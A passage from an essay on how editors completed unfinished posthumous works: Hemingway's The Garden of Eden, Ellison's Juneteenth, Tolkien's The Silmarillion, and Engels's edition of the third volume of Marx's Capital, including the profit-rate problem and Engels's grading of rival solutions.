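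Jenks cut the Sheldons entirely. He told the *New York Times* in 1985 that he didn't believe Hemingway had "integrated" their story into the rest of the novel. He may well have been right, but an author can fix a loose subplot by tying it in as well as by cutting it. *Restoring the Hemingway Image* says Hemingway apparently meant the Sheldons' marriage to throw light on the Bournes'.

Removing the Sheldons left gaps, which Jenks said he filled "with lines lifted from other sections". Kaori Fairbanks (2022), in *ヘミングウェイ作品におけるマニュスクリプト研究（2）*, a Japanese study of Hemingway's manuscripts, shows the effect on one conversation between David and Catherine. Fairbanks uses an analysis by the scholar Nishio, who numbered seven sentences in their manuscript order. In the published book, Jenks put them in a different order and mixed them with sentences from the end of the manuscript's first chapter. He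 was therefore moving Hemingway's sentences between chapters as well as deleting them, and the result is a conversation Hemingway never wrote.

### How the novel got its ending

Hemingway had written two endings, so Jenks did not need to invent one. John Leonard, a reader in San Francisco, described both in a letter to The New York Review of Books in 2000. In one, David and Catherine are together again on a beach. They recall their early marriage light-heartedly, then remember that their friend Barbara killed herself and that Catherine has been in a Swiss sanatorium. Catherine proposes that they die together if she breaks down again. Marita isn't mentioned. In the other ending, in chapters 39 to 46, Catherine has gone, David has rewritten the burned stories, and Marita is his lover and muse.

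The published novel ends much like the version with Marita, and that choice has decent grounds. Hemingway was still working on those chapters in February 1959, and he had listed the beach scene, apparently on the back of an envelope, as a "provisional final Chapter written May 1958 when thought something might happen". The scholar Rose Marie Burwell dates the beach scene to 1950, but it would still be the earlier ending.

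The note on the envelope also supports the opposite choice. "Something might happen" suggests that Hemingway was afraid of dying before he could finish the book. If so, he wanted the beach scene as the ending in case he never finished, and he never did. He may have changed his mind after writing the Marita chapters, but he left no instruction either way.

Jenks could hardly have used the beach scene in any case, since it depends on the suicide of a character he had removed. Cutting the Sheldons had largely determined the ending. Thomas Flanagan, the critic to whom Leonard was replying, called it an open question whether Jenks had simply wanted to tidy things up, and thought neither ending was adequate to the material.

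### The publisher's note and Solomon's charge

Scribner's told readers about the editing in a 74-word note, which listed "some cuts", routine copy-editing and a few minor interpolations, and ended with the sentence "In every significant respect the work is all the author's." The novelist Barbara Probst Solomon disagreed, writing in *The New Republic* in 1987 that "in almost no significant respect is this book the author's". She believed that Hemingway had meant the novel as his final summation on art, love and the body, and that readers would not find those ideas in the published book.

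The best defence of Jenks is that somebody had to cut the manuscript, and Hemingway would have done so himself. Baker had found the full version so repetitious that it seemed interminable. Even Leonard, who admired it, thought Hemingway had lost the art of leaving things out. Time quotes a 1947 letter in which Hemingway says the book is getting very big but "I cut the hell out of it periodically". Jenks said he tried to make the same sorts of decisions as the author, but the evidence that Hemingway would have cut a great deal doesn't show which parts he would have chosen. Cooke had the same problem with Mahler, because he couldn't work out which notes to change just from knowing that Mahler revised heavily.

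The style of the edited novel can't show whether the edit is faithful either. Time's reviewer found the language and rhythms unmistakably Hemingway's, but that would be true of almost any 72,000 words taken from the manuscript. A listener might hear where Süssmayr took over from Mozart, but a reader can't tell from the style of the remaining text that a subplot is missing.

Scholars who compared *The Garden of Eden* with its manuscript have mostly sided against Scribner's. Nesmith (2001), in *"The Law of an Ancient God" and the Editing of Hemingway's Garden of Eden*, surveyed the controversy and listed the changes marked on the final edited typescript. Robert W. Trogdon (the Hemingway scholar, not the Trogdon who writes on complete artworks) judges the posthumous Hemingway books unreliable guides to what Hemingway intended and calls for someone to restore the texts in *Posthumous Publications*.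 Carl Eby's *Reading Hemingway's The Garden of Eden* (Kent State University Press, 2023) followed thirty years of research and was the first book to show readers which parts Scribner's had kept, altered and discarded, whereas Cooke's Mahler score gave its users comparable information on every page from the start.

Solomon's charge goes too far. The Bournes' marriage, Marita and the African stories are all Hemingway's, and Engelsberg Ideas points out that more of the couple's sexual experiment survives than Solomon allowed. But the publisher's note was misleading, because nobody would guess from "some cuts" that two-thirds of the text was missing. The Los Angeles Times reviewer put it best: "The words are Hemingway's, but the book is not." He added that his judgments on Hemingway had to be provisional because someone had tampered with the evidence, yet he ended the review by lamenting Hemingway's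 artistic decline.

### Callahan's *Juneteenth*

Ellison published *Invisible Man* in 1952 and spent the rest of his life on a second novel. In 1967 a fire at his summer house destroyed a large batch of revisions, more than three hundred pages according to Boston Review (1999). In 1980 he told a friend that he had recaptured the story, which had tripled in length. He died in 1994, two months after telling *The New Yorker* that there would be "something very soon". University of Colorado Boulder's *CU Associate Professor Helps Bring Ralph Ellison's Unfinished Second Novel* (2010) reports that he left 27 boxes of papers, including more than 460 computer files on 84 disks, but no instructions. French's *Juneteenth* (1999) reports that he hadn't settled on a title, so archivists at the Library of Congress called the book "The Hickman Novel".

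The label refers to Hickman, a black jazz trombonist turned preacher who brings up a boy of uncertain race named Bliss. Bliss runs away, passes as white and becomes Senator Sunraider, a notorious racist. When a gunman shoots him in the Senate, Sunraider asks for Hickman, and the two talk over the past at his hospital bed. A white reporter named McIntyre narrates another large part of the manuscript, about the shooting and its aftermath.

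John Callahan, a professor of humanities and a friend of Ellison's for sixteen years, became his literary executor. He edited more than 2,000 pages into a novel of about 350, *Juneteenth*, which focuses on Hickman and the senator and leaves out McIntyre's narrative. He explained in Seattle Weekly's *The Calculus of 'Juneteenth'* that Ellison had reworked the published part the most and that it was "pretty much as he wanted it to be". He also thought it stood alone better than anything else in the papers.

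People suggested that Callahan finish the story or build a trilogy from Ellison's notes, but he and Ellison's widow, Fanny, agreed to print only what Ellison had written. He was stricter than Christopher Tolkien, who wrote some new narrative for his father's *Silmarillion* and later regretted it. But Callahan used the notes to order the sections, and added three chapters and several passages from elsewhere in the manuscript to make the story coherent. He admitted to feeling "uneasily Procrustean" about stretching some parts and lopping others.

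Most of the objections were about the book's structure. Kakutani (1999), in the *New York Times* review *'Juneteenth'*, argued that Callahan had changed the entire structure, turning what Ellison had planned as a many-voiced epic into a linear novel about one man. Rogin (2000), in *On the Secret Joke at the Centre of American Identity*, called the book "a set of fragments masquerading as a whole". The angriest critic, Greg Tate, wrote in The Village Voice's *The Executor's Song* that the claim that this was an Ellison novel at all was "monstrously fraudulent", and said Callahan should have published the complete manuscript instead.

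Metroactive's reviewer made a more practical complaint, that readers couldn't tell which passages Ellison had considered finished. When a transition was clumsy, they couldn't know whether Ellison had left it rough or Callahan had created it by joining passages.

Some reviewers saw merit in the result. Boston Review said Callahan had "ably quarried" the book from a mass of papers. *Emancipation Proclamation*, the review in The Nation, called the book coherent but favored publishing all 2,000 pages, even loose in a box.

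### What the longer edition revealed

Callahan had promised to publish the rest, and in 2010 he and Adam Bradley brought out *Three Days Before the Shooting...*, which prints the drafts in more than 1,100 pages. Callahan told Publishers Weekly (2010) that while editing *Juneteenth* he had realised the papers were more an archive than a single work. Readers of the new volume could to some extent arrange the texts for themselves.

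The drafts disagree about basic facts. In *Juneteenth*, a review of the 2010 edition in The Critical Flame, Katherine Evans Pritchard notes that 44 or 50 of Hickman's parishioners fly to Washington, depending on the draft, and that they arrive two or three days before the shooting. A scene at the house of an old man named Jessie Rockmore appears at least three times. Ellison planned it as the link between Hickman's story and McIntyre's, and his notes show that he meant to bring Hickman into a late version told by McIntyre, but he never did.

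With the drafts in print, readers could check some of the complaints about *Juneteenth*. The Nation's reviewer had been sure that the missing pages would explain the assassin, and they do. He is Severen, the senator's estranged son, whom readers first meet in McIntyre's memories of wartime Europe. Kakutani had complained that *Juneteenth* never makes Bliss's change into a racist politician convincing, but allowed that the omitted pages might deal with it. Pritchard found that even the long edition never reveals exactly why Bliss left the people who raised him. Nobody could have told from *Juneteenth* alone that Callahan had created the first gap by cutting and that Ellison had left the second.

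The longer edition also weakened one of Callahan's reasons for the short one. Callahan had said that he and Ellison were both aiming at a single volume, but Pritchard says Ellison first conceived a trilogy, and Tate had heard that Ellison considered publishing in three volumes. Ellison may never have decided even how many volumes there would be.

Pritchard wonders whether the fragmentation was partly deliberate, since a film-maker in the novel remarks that "Pictures aren't made in a straight line." A character's remark is weak evidence of the author's plan. When people asked Ellison how the book was going, he would say he was working on the transitions, which suggests that he wanted the pieces to connect.

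Callahan and Bradley came to doubt that Ellison could have connected the parts of his novel. They wrote that the more they learned, the harder it became to imagine him finishing the book, even with several more good years. That makes it awkward to ask which version is closer to the novel he would have published, because he might never have published one. Hemingway might never have published *The Garden of Eden* either. The Los Angeles Times reviewer thought he had held it back because he knew it wasn't good enough.

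David Foster Wallace's editor had a similar problem with *The Pale King*. When Wallace died in 2008, he left the chapters in a computer file where someone would find them, but no plan for their order. Michael Pietsch, who had edited his *Infinite Jest*, chose an order and published the book in 2011 without writing an ending. He aimed for completeness rather than concision, and said he didn't feel free to edit Wallace's words "without him there to respond to them". Wallace had answered one suggested cut to *Infinite Jest* by offering 5,000 words of theoretical argument against it. Pietsch's restraint protected the wording, but he still had to decide what readers would learn first. Wallace wrote nonlinear novels, so the plot helped Pietsch less with the order than it would have helped Jenks.

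### Whose intentions an editor should follow

Editors were arguing about how to treat an author's intentions long before these books appeared. *Intentionalism* names Fredson Bowers as the founder of the school that tries to recover those intentions and G. Thomas Tanselle as its leading representative. An author may have different intentions at the beginning, middle and end of a work, and editors of this school usually try to establish the final ones. This rule works well if, for example, a novelist corrected the second edition of a novel and a printer garbled the third.

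For *The Garden of Eden*, the author's intention is a usable standard only sentence by sentence. Peter Shillingsburg, in an extract under *intentionality* in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing, distinguishes what an author meant from the sequence of words and punctuation the author intended to write down. He thinks editors should concern themselves with the sequence because they can't recover the meaning with certainty. Hemingway intended a particular sequence on every page he wrote, even if he might have changed it later. This is enough to condemn the conversation that Jenks assembled from different chapters, but it doesn't show whether the Sheldons belonged in the finished novel. An editor who followed Hemingway's latest wording would probably print a very long book with the Marita ending, and Hemingway hadn't decided to publish that book either.

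The rule would have led Ellison's editor away from *Juneteenth*. Ellison's late computer files mostly follow Hickman around Washington, Georgia and Oklahoma. The last episode he saved seems to have been the Rockmore scene, narrated by McIntyre, and Callahan left McIntyre's narrative out. Callahan chose the part Ellison had revised most rather than the part he worked on last. Heavy revision is a reasonable sign of what an author cared about, though it can also mean that he was stuck.

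Kenneth Price, also in the Lexicon, doubts that a writer's last choices deserve special weight, since people may not be at their sharpest or most daring late in life. He has a point about the quality of those choices, but a bad choice can still be the author's final intention.

Hans Zeller objects to the whole approach, arguing that intentions change over time and that an editor who claims to know them ends up relying on artistic intuition or on having known the author. His example of an editor who relied on knowing the author is Max Brod, who edited the manuscripts of his friend Franz Kafka. Callahan and Pietsch also knew their authors well. Their friendships may have given them a good sense of what the two men valued, but neither reported that the author had told him how the book should go.

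Jerome McGann took a different view in *A Critique of Modern Textual Criticism* (1983). He held that texts result from authors' dealings with others, such as publishers and editors. He placed final authority over a literary work in "the actual structure of the agreements" between the author and the institution (quoted in Shmoop's *Jerome McGann Quotes*).

Hemingway never agreed to any version of *The Garden of Eden*, so by McGann's test the 1986 text has the publisher's authority but not the author's. Scribner's famous tradition of heavy editing doesn't change this. Chronicles compares Jenks's job to the one Maxwell Perkins did for the same firm when he cut and pasted Thomas Wolfe's enormous manuscripts, but Wolfe was alive to argue with Perkins. Ellison did agree to versions of parts of his novel, because he published excerpts from it between 1959 and 1977. McGann's test would give those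 excerpts authority as separate pieces, but not the order in which Callahan set the sections of *Juneteenth*.

Some editors define the social approach more broadly. *Sociology of texts* describes it as attending to everyone who helps to make, distribute and receive a text, including booksellers and critics. On this definition, Jenks's 1986 version of *Garden of Eden* matters because it changed the popular idea of Hemingway, but that change is not evidence that Hemingway would have cut the Sheldons.

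An editor can also print the drafts without choosing between them. John Bryant, another contributor to the Lexicon, calls works that exist in several versions "fluid texts" and treats them as material evidence of an author's shifting intentions. When the author never made a decision, printing the drafts works better than the other approaches. If Ellison never decided whether there were 44 parishioners or 50, printing both numbers is accurate, and choosing one goes beyond the facts.

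Even so, the editors of *Three Days* had to make choices. They were working for general readers, so they limited their commentary to introductory notes and left out footnotes. According to The Harvard Crimson, Callahan told a Harvard audience that they had given some of Ellison's notes "more weight and heft" to create the narrative. An editor who puts one draft first and another in an appendix tells readers which to take more seriously. One review of *Reading Hemingway's The Garden of Eden* describes self-editing as an essential part of the creative process. If that is right, an editor who selects for a dead author takes over some of the authorship, even without adding a word.

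Ellison disliked the idea of readers completing his unfinished work. In a note that Callahan printed at the back of *Juneteenth*, he wrote that "incompletion of form" lets readers impose their own imagination "with too little control from the author", so he preferred not to show work until it was nearly complete. Rogin reads this as a rebuke to *Juneteenth*. The objection applies more strongly to the 2010 edition, which Callahan had described in advance as a "do-it-yourself kit". An edition can faithfully record Ellison's papers and still be one he would have hated to see published.

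Publishing the full manuscript also leaves readers with a lot of work. By 2000 Flanagan had come to agree with Solomon that Hemingway's heirs should publish all 2,400 pages of *The Garden of Eden*, but in the same letter he said he hadn't read them and that oxen could not drag him to the task.

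## Tolkien's Silmarillion

Christopher Tolkien took more freedom with *The Silmarillion* than John Callahan, who printed only what Ralph Ellison had written. Christopher's father, J. R. R. Tolkien, the author of *The Lord of the Rings*, left the book unfinished when he died in 1973. Most of the text published in 1977 comes from his papers, but in one chapter Christopher changed the plot and made up the death of a major character. Christopher then spent eighteen years on a twelve-volume edition of the drafts, *The History of Middle-earth*, which showed readers what he had done, and in the eleventh volume he wrote that he had gone too far.

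### Fifty-six years of drafts

*The Silmarillion* is the ancient history of the world of *The Lord of the Rings*. It mainly follows the Elves, who never die of old age, and their ruinous wars to recover three jewels, the Silmarils, from the dark god Morgoth. Tolkien wrote the first of the stories in 1917, while on sick leave from the army, and kept revising them for the rest of his life. A University of Oxford (2021) lecture distinguishes the 1977 book from the much wider body of drafts, which scholars also call "The Silmarillion" but write in quotation marks.

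Christopher Tolkien inherited 70 boxes of his father's papers, almost none of them dated or numbered, according to an interview with *Le Monde* translated by Worldcrunch (2012). Christopher's wife, Baillie, recalled that J.R.R. Tolkien used to carry armfuls of pages between Oxford and Bournemouth in a suitcase, and sometimes started work on whichever sheet he pulled out first.

Christopher could sort his father's papers, but they contradicted one another. *Christopher Tolkien, 'The Silmarillion'* (1977), an essay he wrote when the book came out, describes "waves" of revision that petered out or ran into later waves, leaving parallel versions that often disagreed at essential turns in the story. Tolkien rewrote much of the book in the 1950s but left the last chapters as they were in 1930. *CotW* (Kreuzer, 2006), a newsgroup discussion of one of those chapters, quotes Christopher comparing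 the point where the later writing stops to "the brink of a great cliff", with an ancient plain far below.

In the late 1950s Tolkien also turned against the setting. In the story as he had written it, the world is flat at first, and the Sun and Moon appear only after Morgoth has destroyed the two trees that lit the home of the gods. Real Elvish's *It Always Had Been a Vast Globe…* (2024) quotes him calling the origin of the Sun and Moon "astronomically absurd" and describes his attempt to make the world round from the beginning. But the Silmarils are precious because they hold the last light of the two trees, and they would matter less if the Sun had always shone. Tolkien never rewrote the legends to fit the new plan.

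*The Lord of the Rings* caused further trouble, because Tolkien had published it and could not easily change it. Galadriel, for example, is an important Elf in that book and old enough to have lived through the earlier history, so he had to give her a place in that history. He was still changing her story in the last year of his life. An essay on the Tolkien Society site quotes Christopher saying in a 1992 documentary that his father deeply wanted to finish *The Silmarillion*, but that the task had become too large and his father was too tired.

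### How Christopher Tolkien made one text

Few completers have known an author's work as well as Christopher Tolkien knew his father's. He listened to the stories from a footstool at six or seven, and later typed the manuscripts and drew the maps. They both understood that he would take over if his father died first. But Christopher wrote in 1994 that his father, who often discussed his work freely, had never given him a hint of how the finished book should be organised.

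Christopher Tolkien first planned a book that would show the competing versions, but gave it up because he feared readers would have to study it to follow it. Guy Gavriel Kay, a young Canadian who later became a fantasy novelist, helped him in 1974 and 1975. The Tolkien scholar Charles Noad credits Kay with the idea of a single finished narrative, and Tolkien Gateway's *Guy Gavriel Kay* quotes Christopher saying that he discussed "almost every substantial change" with Kay. Some fans believe Kay wrote parts of the book. John R. (2020), in *Kay and Christopher*, knows of no evidence for this, and Christopher described the most heavily altered chapter as one "that I finally wrote".

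Christopher says in his foreword that he selected and arranged the material to produce "the most coherent and internally self-consistent narrative". In his 1977 essay he called the result "emphatically my father's book and in no sense mine" and "a work of organization, not of completion". He acknowledged modifying the last few chapters in places to make them coherent, but this understated his changes to at least the chapter on the ruin of Doriath.

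### What he changed in the ruin of Doriath

Doriath is a forest kingdom ruled by the Elf Thingol, who owns one of the Silmarils. His wife, Melian, is a lesser divinity who protects the kingdom with a magical barrier called the Girdle.

In Tolkien's early versions, a man named Húrin brings Thingol a dragon's hoard cursed by a dwarf. Thingol hires Dwarves to work the gold, quarrels with them and drives them out. They come back with an army, kill him and sack his kingdom.

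The difficulty is that an army should not be able to get through the Girdle. The problem arose only when Tolkien made Melian more powerful, since her counterpart in the earliest version had no such barrier. In a later note, which Christopher printed in *The War of the Jewels* (1994), Tolkien reminded himself that no hostile army could enter Doriath, and that Thingol would somehow have to be lured outside and killed there. Melian would then leave, and the Girdle would fall. Tolkien had decided the order of events, but he never wrote the episode in which Thingol is lured out.

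Christopher and Kay kept that order but wrote a different beginning. The table compares the two, using Christopher's list of changes and the plot summary in Tolkien Gateway's *Of the Ruin of Doriath*.

| Part of the story | Tolkien's versions | 1977 text |
|---|---|---|
| What Húrin brings | a cursed hoard of gold, carried by outlaws | a single necklace, with no curse and no outlaws |
| Where the necklace comes from | Dwarves make it from the hoard | Dwarves made it long before for an Elf king |
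| How Thingol dies | outside his halls, when the Dwarves return with an army | in a smithy inside his halls, killed by the Dwarves who have just set the Silmaril in the necklace |
| How the army gets in | unresolved in the later plans | Melian leaves in grief, and the Girdle falls |

The chapter's opening, on Húrin's wanderings, comes from a narrative of the 1950s, and Kreuzer found that the later part matches the 1930 version almost word for word. Christopher wrote the scenes that join them. The printed text doesn't mark the joins, unlike Cooke's score of Mahler's Tenth, which marks them with small notes.

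Leading scholars mistook a scene Tolkien did not write for his own work. Tom Shippey singled out the moment when Thingol dies in the dark with his eyes on the Silmaril, and credited it to Tolkien's gift for memorable images. Noad reports this in John R.'s *Charles Noad comments (was Christopher's Masterpiece)* (2020), and a reader there adds that Verlyn Flieger and Brian Rosebury made the same mistake. This is better evidence of a good imitation than the Bonn team's tests of its machine-made Beethoven, because these scholars had studied Tolkien for years and were writing for publication. They also had no reason to be suspicious, since the book had Tolkien's name on it. The scene fits the book's style and themes very well, but Tolkien had planned something else.

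### The retraction

The One Wiki to Rule Them All's *Of the Ruin of Doriath* quotes Christopher Tolkien from *The War of the Jewels*, where he wrote that he had "fundamentally changed" the story and that some essential features had "no authority whatever" in his father's writings. In the 1970s he had thought he had to either alter the story or give up the idea of a unified book. He later considered this a mistake and thought he could and should have overcome the difficulties "without so far overstepping the bounds of the editorial function".

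Christopher Tolkien also regretted omitting a long episode about the forest people of Brethil from *The Wanderings of Húrin*, a narrative his father wrote in the 1950s. He had left it out because it was too dense to retell briefly. He came to see the cut as "an excessive tampering with my father's actual thought and intention", and it made him wonder whether he should have attempted a unified *Silmarillion* at all.

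Christopher Tolkien's criticism of his own book is stronger testimony than Süssmayr's letter claiming credit for work on the Requiem, because it damaged the book's reputation and he had printed the drafts that let others check him. He also seems to have had doubts from the start. He told *Le Monde* that he had immediately thought the book was "good, but a little false", and that he had dreamed of his father searching anxiously for *The Silmarillion* while he dreaded what would happen when his father found it. In public, though, he had called the book "in no sense mine". A completer's statements at publication are therefore probably weak evidence of how faithful the completion is.

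The retraction doesn't establish what the chapter should have been, though. Christopher said the difficulties could be solved but did not publish a new solution. When he returned to the story in *Beren and Lúthien* (2017), he used his father's old account, including its explanation of how the Dwarves got past the Girdle.

### Kane's audit

In *Arda Reconstructed* (2009), Douglas Charles Kane compared *The Silmarillion*, paragraph by paragraph, with the drafts in *The History of Middle-earth* and a few other books, extending to the whole book what Christopher had done for one chapter. Kane told Collier (2009), in *Interview with Douglas C. Kane on Arda Reconstructed*, that the tracing took about eight months and that 23 tables give the main source of each paragraph and any others that Christopher merged into it. Ordway (2011), in a review also titled *Arda Reconstructed*, checked a sample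 of the comparisons and found them accurate.

Kane found that most of the sentences in The Silmarillion come from somewhere in Tolkien's writings, but that Christopher often moved them between chapters or built single sentences out of several sources. Christopher also modernised old-fashioned wording and trimmed description. Kane was arguing against the common beliefs that Christopher wrote the book from his father's notes and that he merely tidied it.

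Besides the rewriting of the Doriath chapter, Kane objects to four tendencies in the editing. Christopher cut much of the philosophical speculation. He heavily condensed some stories, especially the fall of the city of Gondolin. He removed the passages explaining which characters had handed down each legend. He also reduced the role of female characters, which Kane considers the worst fault.

One of Kane's examples of the last tendency is that Galadriel is "beautiful and valiant" in the source but only "beautiful" in the book. Christopher can't have made that cut to save space. But he also shortened descriptions of men. The Elf Fëanor no longer strides into a room "tall and threatening" with a fire of anger in his eyes. A list of examples can't show that women lost more, because that depends on what share of the material about each sex he cut.

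The most serious objection to Kane's method is that he never saw the manuscripts. Christopher read a sample of Kane's work in 2006 and told him that *The History of Middle-earth* does not include enough to show which changes had his father's authority, because it severely shortens a private study of more than 2,600 closely typed pages. For the creation myth, Christopher printed one version in full and listed only the significant differences in the next, but Kane assumed the two were identical wherever no difference was listed. So a phrase that seems to be Christopher's could be Tolkien's, from an unpublished page. This objection does not apply to the Doriath chapter, because Christopher said that he had printed everything his father wrote on that story apart from a few details.

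*Arda Reconstructed by Douglas Charles Kane* (2016), an unsigned review, objects that Kane judges the published *Silmarillion* by Tolkien's intentions, although "there cannot be any intention without finality" and Tolkien never reached finality. This objection goes too far, because Tolkien labelled the *Athrabeth*, his dialogue between an Elf and a human about death, for inclusion as an appendix to *The Silmarillion*, and Christopher left it out. Tolkien might have changed his mind later, but the label records a decision, and Kane was right to point out that the published book does not follow it. The reviewer's complaint that Kane brings in scholarship Christopher couldn't have known in 1977 is more justified.

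When Ordway finished Kane's book, she was ready to declare *The Silmarillion* too compromised to count as Tolkien's work. She later wondered whether reading only about changes had affected her judgment, since any audit that lists alterations shows little of what the editor left alone.

### Consistency as a standard

Christopher judged his text by its internal consistency, and it's not clear that his father would have. Tolkien did care about contradictions. Baillie remembered him getting bogged down in chronological details, and he wanted the book to stand beside *The Lord of the Rings*. But Christopher wrote in his 1977 essay that his father seldom resolved a contradiction by discarding something. Tolkien preferred to look further into the story, as if the answer were already there, and this usually produced more story. Christopher had to finish the book, so he often resolved contradictions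 by cutting.

Tolkien also presented the legends as poems and chronicles written by people inside his world, which could have made some contradictions acceptable, since real chroniclers disagree about how kings died. He had not settled how to use this framing, so he may not have wanted two accounts of Thingol's death in one book. But Christopher removed most of the framing, and without it any disagreement between the stories looks like an error.

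Consistency also did little to help Christopher choose a solution. The story could not consistently include both the Dwarves' army and an unbroken Girdle, but he could have let a traitor open the way, weakened the Girdle or had Thingol lured outside. Any of these would have made the chapter as consistent as the murder in the smithy did.

### The latest plan or the most finished text

Christopher kept the flat world and cut lines from the late drafts that did not fit it. Kane thinks he was right. A round world would have required far more invention than the Doriath chapter did. One problem, raised in the essay on the Tolkien Society site, is why the Elves would still revere the goddess who lit the stars if the stars had formed by gravity. Bowers and Tanselle recommended following the author's final intentions, which here would have meant choosing the round world, for which Tolkien had written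 hardly any narrative. But an editor who instead followed the most finished text would have to publish a cosmology that Tolkien had come to find absurd.

Christopher did not follow either rule throughout. He omitted most of *The Wanderings of Húrin* and all of the *Athrabeth*, though both were late and written out at length. He may have had a good artistic reason for leaving out the philosophy in the *Athrabeth*. In a 2009 interview, quoted in geordie's thread *Interview with Christopher Tolkien*, he said that his father's later preoccupation with theology and philosophy had led to "incompatibilities of tone". To lead up to the death of the Elf king Fingon, he used an older version rather than a more recent revision, and Kane, usually a critic, approves. Each of these choices is faithful to something Tolkien wrote, but a different editor could have made the opposite choice and also claimed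 to be faithful.

Christopher eventually returned to the kind of book he had given up in the 1970s, one that prints several versions of the same story, with *Beren and Lúthien* and *The Fall of Gondolin* (2018). According to Noad, Kay has said publicly that he opposed publishing the unfinished texts in *The History of Middle-earth*. Without those volumes, Kane could not have made his tables, and scholars would probably still praise Tolkien for the scene in the smithy.

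## The third volume of Marx's Capital

Friedrich Engels published the third volume of Karl Marx's *Capital* in 1894 and died the next year. Readers could not compare it with Marx's manuscript for almost a century, whereas Christopher Tolkien let readers check his changes to *The Silmarillion* by publishing the drafts himself. Engels had worked closely with Marx for about forty years. Because *Capital* is an argument rather than a story or a symphony, people have asked whether the finished volume is true as well as whether it is Marx's. While preparing the volume, Engels challenged other economists to solve a famous problem that Marx had solved in the unpublished manuscript, and he later graded their answers.

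### What Marx left and what Engels knew

Marx drafted the third volume mainly in 1864 and 1865, before he finished the first, which came out in 1867. He lived until 1883 but never wrote another full draft. Fred Moseley (2016), in *Introducción a los Manuscritos Económicos de 1864-65 de Marx*, calls the manuscript very uneven. Three of its seven chapters are close to final form, but parts of the fifth, on interest and credit, are little more than notes and quotations. Marx told Engels in 1866 that nobody but himself could publish the manuscript in readable form.

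Engels knew surprisingly little about the third volume. In April 1868 he asked Marx how he explained merchants' profits, and Marx replied with a long summary of the book, apparently the first he had given Engels. The summary covers the falling rate of profit in three sentences and the chapter on credit in a few lines. Moseley knows of no later discussion between them of the book's contents. Engels told the socialist leader August Bebel that if he had known the book's state, he would have pestered Marx day and night until it was in print. Marx passed on the editing through his daughter Eleanor, saying that Engels should "make something" of the papers. Like Christopher Tolkien, Engels knew the author well but had no instructions about how the book should go.

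### How Engels edited the draft

Engels described his method in his preface to Marx's *Capital Vol. III*. He dictated the whole manuscript to get a legible copy, then tried to make only essential changes and preserve the character of the draft. Where he went beyond editing, he put the passage in brackets and added his initials. Marx had left only a title for chapter 4, on how quickly capital turns over and how this affects the rate of profit, so Engels wrote the chapter and marked it as his own. For chapter 3, he relied partly on a summary of Marx's equations by Samuel Moore, a friend who had studied mathematics at Cambridge.

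Engels tried three times to fill the gaps in the part on credit so that it would contain roughly everything Marx had intended, and failed each time. He concluded that he would have had to read the whole literature on the subject, and that the result "would nevertheless not have been a book by Marx". He therefore arranged the existing material and added linking passages. Deryck Cooke gave much the same reason for not calling his Mahler score a completion.

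In *Marx in Marx's Words* (2002), Carl-Erich Vollgraf and Jürgen Jungnickel, who worked on the MEGA, the scholarly edition of everything Marx and Engels wrote, count more than a hundred rearrangements by Engels in the part on credit alone. The insertions that Engels marked make up about 6 per cent of the third volume. Michael Heinrich's *Engels' Edition of the Third Volume of Capital and Marx's Original Manuscript* (1996) shows that Engels also turned Marx's seven chapters into seven parts with 52 chapters, and 34 headings into 92.

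Engels wanted to give readers Marx's own words, but he told the Russian translator Nikolai Danielson in 1889 that he also felt a duty to make the overall line of argument clear. Heinrich thinks these aims exclude each other, which is true if the editor pursues both in the same text, as Engels did. Cooke avoided this conflict by printing Mahler's short score underneath his own orchestration, and Engels could have avoided it by putting his explanations in notes.

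### The challenge of 1885

Admirers of the German economist Johann Karl Rodbertus had accused Marx of plagiarising him. In the preface to Marx's *Capital Volume II*, Engels challenged them to show how good Rodbertus was by using his economics to solve a problem that had helped to wreck David Ricardo's school around 1830.

Marx held, roughly as Ricardo had, that the value of a product depends on the labour needed to make it. In his theory, profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond the cost of their wages, while machines and materials only pass on the value they already have. A business that spends most of its money on workers should therefore make more profit than an equally large one that spends most on machines. In practice, though, businesses with equal capital tend to earn about equal profits.

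Marx's own example has five capitals of 100 each, in industries that divide the money differently between wages and everything else. He assumes that workers in every industry produce surplus value equal to their wages. To keep the sums simple, the last three columns of the table are also calculated as if each industry used up all its machinery within the year.

| Industry | Machinery and materials | Wages | Surplus value | Value of product | Price at equal profit | Price minus value |
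|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 122 | +2 |
| II | 70 | 30 | 30 | 130 | 122 | −8 |
| III | 60 | 40 | 40 | 140 | 122 | −18 |
| IV | 85 | 15 | 15 | 115 | 122 | +7 |
| V | 95 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 122 | +17 |
| Total | 390 | 110 | 110 | 610 | 610 | 0 |

If every industry sold its product at its value, industry III would earn 40 per cent and industry V only 5 per cent. Owners would move their capital from V to III. *Guide to Marx's Capital* (Eldred and Roth, 1978) quotes Marx's explanation that such movements change supply until the average profit is the same everywhere. III's product becomes more plentiful and its price falls from 140 to 122, while V's becomes scarcer and its price rises from 105 to 122. Each capital then earns 22, which is the total surplus value of 110 divided by five.

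The gains and losses cancel out, so total prices still equal total values, and total profit equals total surplus value. On this account, labour determines how much profit there is, and competition determines how capitalists share it. Engels had asked for this kind of answer, one that showed how equal profits could arise not only without violating the law of value but "on the very basis of it". He expected to publish Marx's solution within months, but it took him nine years.

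### The answers and Engels's grades

Engels graded the answers in his preface of 1894. None came from Rodbertus's admirers, the people he had challenged.

Wilhelm Lexis, an economics professor, took up the question in an 1885 review of the second volume. He argued that it has no solution if every commodity must sell at its value. In his account, capitalists as a class divide the total surplus value according to how much capital each has invested. Some then get prices above value and others below, and the differences balance. Engels wrote that Lexis had not solved the problem but had formulated it "on the whole correctly", if loosely and shallowly.

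In an 1889 pamphlet, Conrad Schmidt reasoned that a capitalist can get a surplus product only by advancing capital, so the past labour stored in that capital counts as labour needed for the surplus product. Surplus products would then exchange in proportion to capital. Engels called this "extremely ingenious" but wrong, because it treats past labour as if it created new value, which Marx denied. Schmidt made a second attempt a few years later, arguing from competition, and Engels rejected that too. But Engels credited him with independently finding Marx's unpublished explanation of why the rate of profit tends to fall, and with working out where merchants' profits come from.

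P. Fireman came closest to Marx's solution. He proposed that commodities sell above their value in industries where machinery and materials take the largest share of capital, and below it where they take the smallest, while total prices equal total values. Marx's table has exactly this pattern. Engels said that Fireman had "placed his finger on the salient point" but had not worked out the connecting steps.

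Engels dismissed three others. Julius Wolf of Zurich argued that more machinery makes workers so much more productive that surplus value rises with it. Achille Loria, an Italian economist, had suggested that Marx never meant to write the promised volume and mentioned it only when he ran out of arguments. Loria now claimed that merchants absorb the extra profits of industries with many workers, but did not explain how they got the power to do so. George Stiebeling, a New York doctor, used the same letter for the surplus value of two factories, and so assumed that the two amounts were equal, which he needed to prove.

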